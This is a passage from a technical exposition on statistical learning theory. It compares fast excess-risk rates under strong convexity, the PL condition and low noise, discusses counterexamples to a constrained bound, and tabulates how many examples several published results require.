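Curvature, smoothness and low noise together can give an even faster rate. Suppose that there is no constraint on w and that the training loss is λ-strongly convex. The minimizer ŵ then satisfies

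‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(w*)‖/λ.

The gradient on the right is an average of n independent gradients with mean zero, so its expected squared norm is σ*²/n. By smoothness, the excess risk is at most (β/2)‖ŵ − w*‖². Therefore

E[F(ŵ)] − F* ≤ βσ*²/(2λ²n) ≤ β²F*/(λ²n),

where the last step uses σ*² ≤ 2βF* for non-negative losses. If F* is of order 1/n, the excess risk is of order 1/n².

The loss (w − z)²/2 shows that an excess risk of order 1/n² is possible and why it requires low noise. This loss has β = λ = 1, and the minimizer of the training loss is the average of the z's. If z is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, F* is about 1/(2n) and the expected excess risk is about 1/(2n²), or 5 × 10⁻⁹ at n = 10,000. If z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, F* is 1/2 and the expected excess risk is 1/(2n), or 0.00005 at the same n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use the second distribution as a counterexample,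 showing that the excess risk is at least 1/(4n) with probability at least 1/12 even though β = λ and the training loss is minimized exactly.

The 1/n² rate applies to a sequence of problems whose noise shrinks as n grows. For a fixed distribution with σ* > 0, the bound falls only like 1/n. If σ* = 0, the calculation gives ŵ = w*, so the excess risk of ŵ is zero. Nikolakakis and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier result under the PL condition, because that result's assumptions already force the training minimizer to have zero population risk.

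Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's high-probability version replaces strong convexity by the PL condition on the training loss. If n is at least 4β/μ, every minimizer has excess risk of order

βσ*² log(1/δ)/(μ²n) + βG² log²(1/δ)/(μ²n²),

where G is the largest gradient norm of a single example at w*. GD with step size 1/β reaches the same order after about 2(β/μ) log n steps, or 1,840 steps for β/μ = 100 and n = 10,000.

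Constraints require care. In 2025, Zhu, Li and colleagues stated a dimension-free 1/n² bound that allowed constrained problems, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen refute it with an example that resembles the missing-coordinates problem. The parameters are u between 0 and 1 and v₁, …, v_d between −1 and 1, with d = 2n. An example is a random index j, with loss

1 − u + (1 − v_j)²/4.

The training loss is zero when u = 1, v_j = 1 for the indices in the training set, and v_j = −1 for the others. At least half the indices are missing from the training set, and each has loss 1, so the population risk is at least 1/2. The PL condition holds only because the slope in u is −1 everywhere, including at the boundary, where u can't increase. The corrected theorem leaves out the part of the gradient that would move the parameters outside the constraint set.

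### Uniform convergence of gradients

Another route to these rates does not use stability. If the population risk satisfies the PL condition, a small population gradient implies a small excess risk. The population gradient at ŵ is at most the training gradient plus the largest difference between the two gradients over all candidates:

‖∇F(ŵ)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(ŵ)‖ + sup ‖∇F(w) − ∇F_S(w)‖.

*Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018) uses this for non-convex problems. The argument works for any algorithm that makes the training gradient small, and the training loss need not satisfy the PL condition.

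Covering a bounded set with small balls limits the largest difference to order √(d/n) for smooth losses, which gives an excess risk of order d/n. For smooth losses that depend on a single linear score, Foster and colleagues obtain order 1/√n in any dimension. That rate is impossible in the worst case even for a single ReLU, max{0, ⟨w, x⟩}, because of its kink. The PL constant μ can also depend on the dimension. In their examples, it shrinks with the smallest variance of the inputs along any direction. A weaker condition, in which the excess risk is at most a multiple of the gradient norm rather than its square, avoids this problem but gives only the 1/√n rate.

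A localized bound on the difference between the empirical and population gradients gives the 1/n² rate. At w*, this difference is about σ*/√n. Moving away from w* adds at most about β‖w − w*‖√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Under the PL condition, the distance to the nearest minimizer is at most ‖∇F(w)‖/μ. Once n exceeds a multiple of β²d/μ², the added term is therefore at most half of ‖∇F(w)‖, and subtracting it from both sides of the bound on ‖∇F(w)‖ removes the dimension from the rate.

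With this method, Li, Tang and Liu (2021), in *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization*, prove an excess risk of order 1/n² + F*/n for multi-pass SGD, ignoring the dependence on δ. They assume that the gradients along the path, multiplied by the square root of the step size, are bounded, but they do not need convexity or a uniform bound on the gradients. The number of steps is of order n⁴, or n² with an extra logarithmic factor if the training loss satisfies the PL condition too. For n = 10,000, these are 10¹⁶ and 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

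In 2017, Zhang, Yang and Jin obtained a 1/n² rate under low noise, for exact minimizers and a strongly convex population risk. The next table compares how many examples each result requires before it applies, for β/μ = 100 and d = 1,000, ignoring logarithms and unspecified constants.

| Result | Where curvature is assumed | Examples required | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and Jin, convex losses | Population risk, strongly convex | (β/λ)d | 100,000 |
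| Li and colleagues | Population risk, PL | (β/μ)²d | 10,000,000 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | Training loss, PL | 4β/μ | 400 |

The last requirement is so small because the PL condition must hold with the same μ for almost every possible training set. Ordinary least squares can violate this condition. If the inputs are coordinate directions and one direction appears only once in the training set, the curvature along it is 2/n, so μ is at most 2/n and 4β/μ is at least 4n. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with fixed λ restores the condition but changes the problem. The other two results assume curvature only on average over the distribution, so they need a number of examples that grows with d to ensure that the training gradients reflect it.
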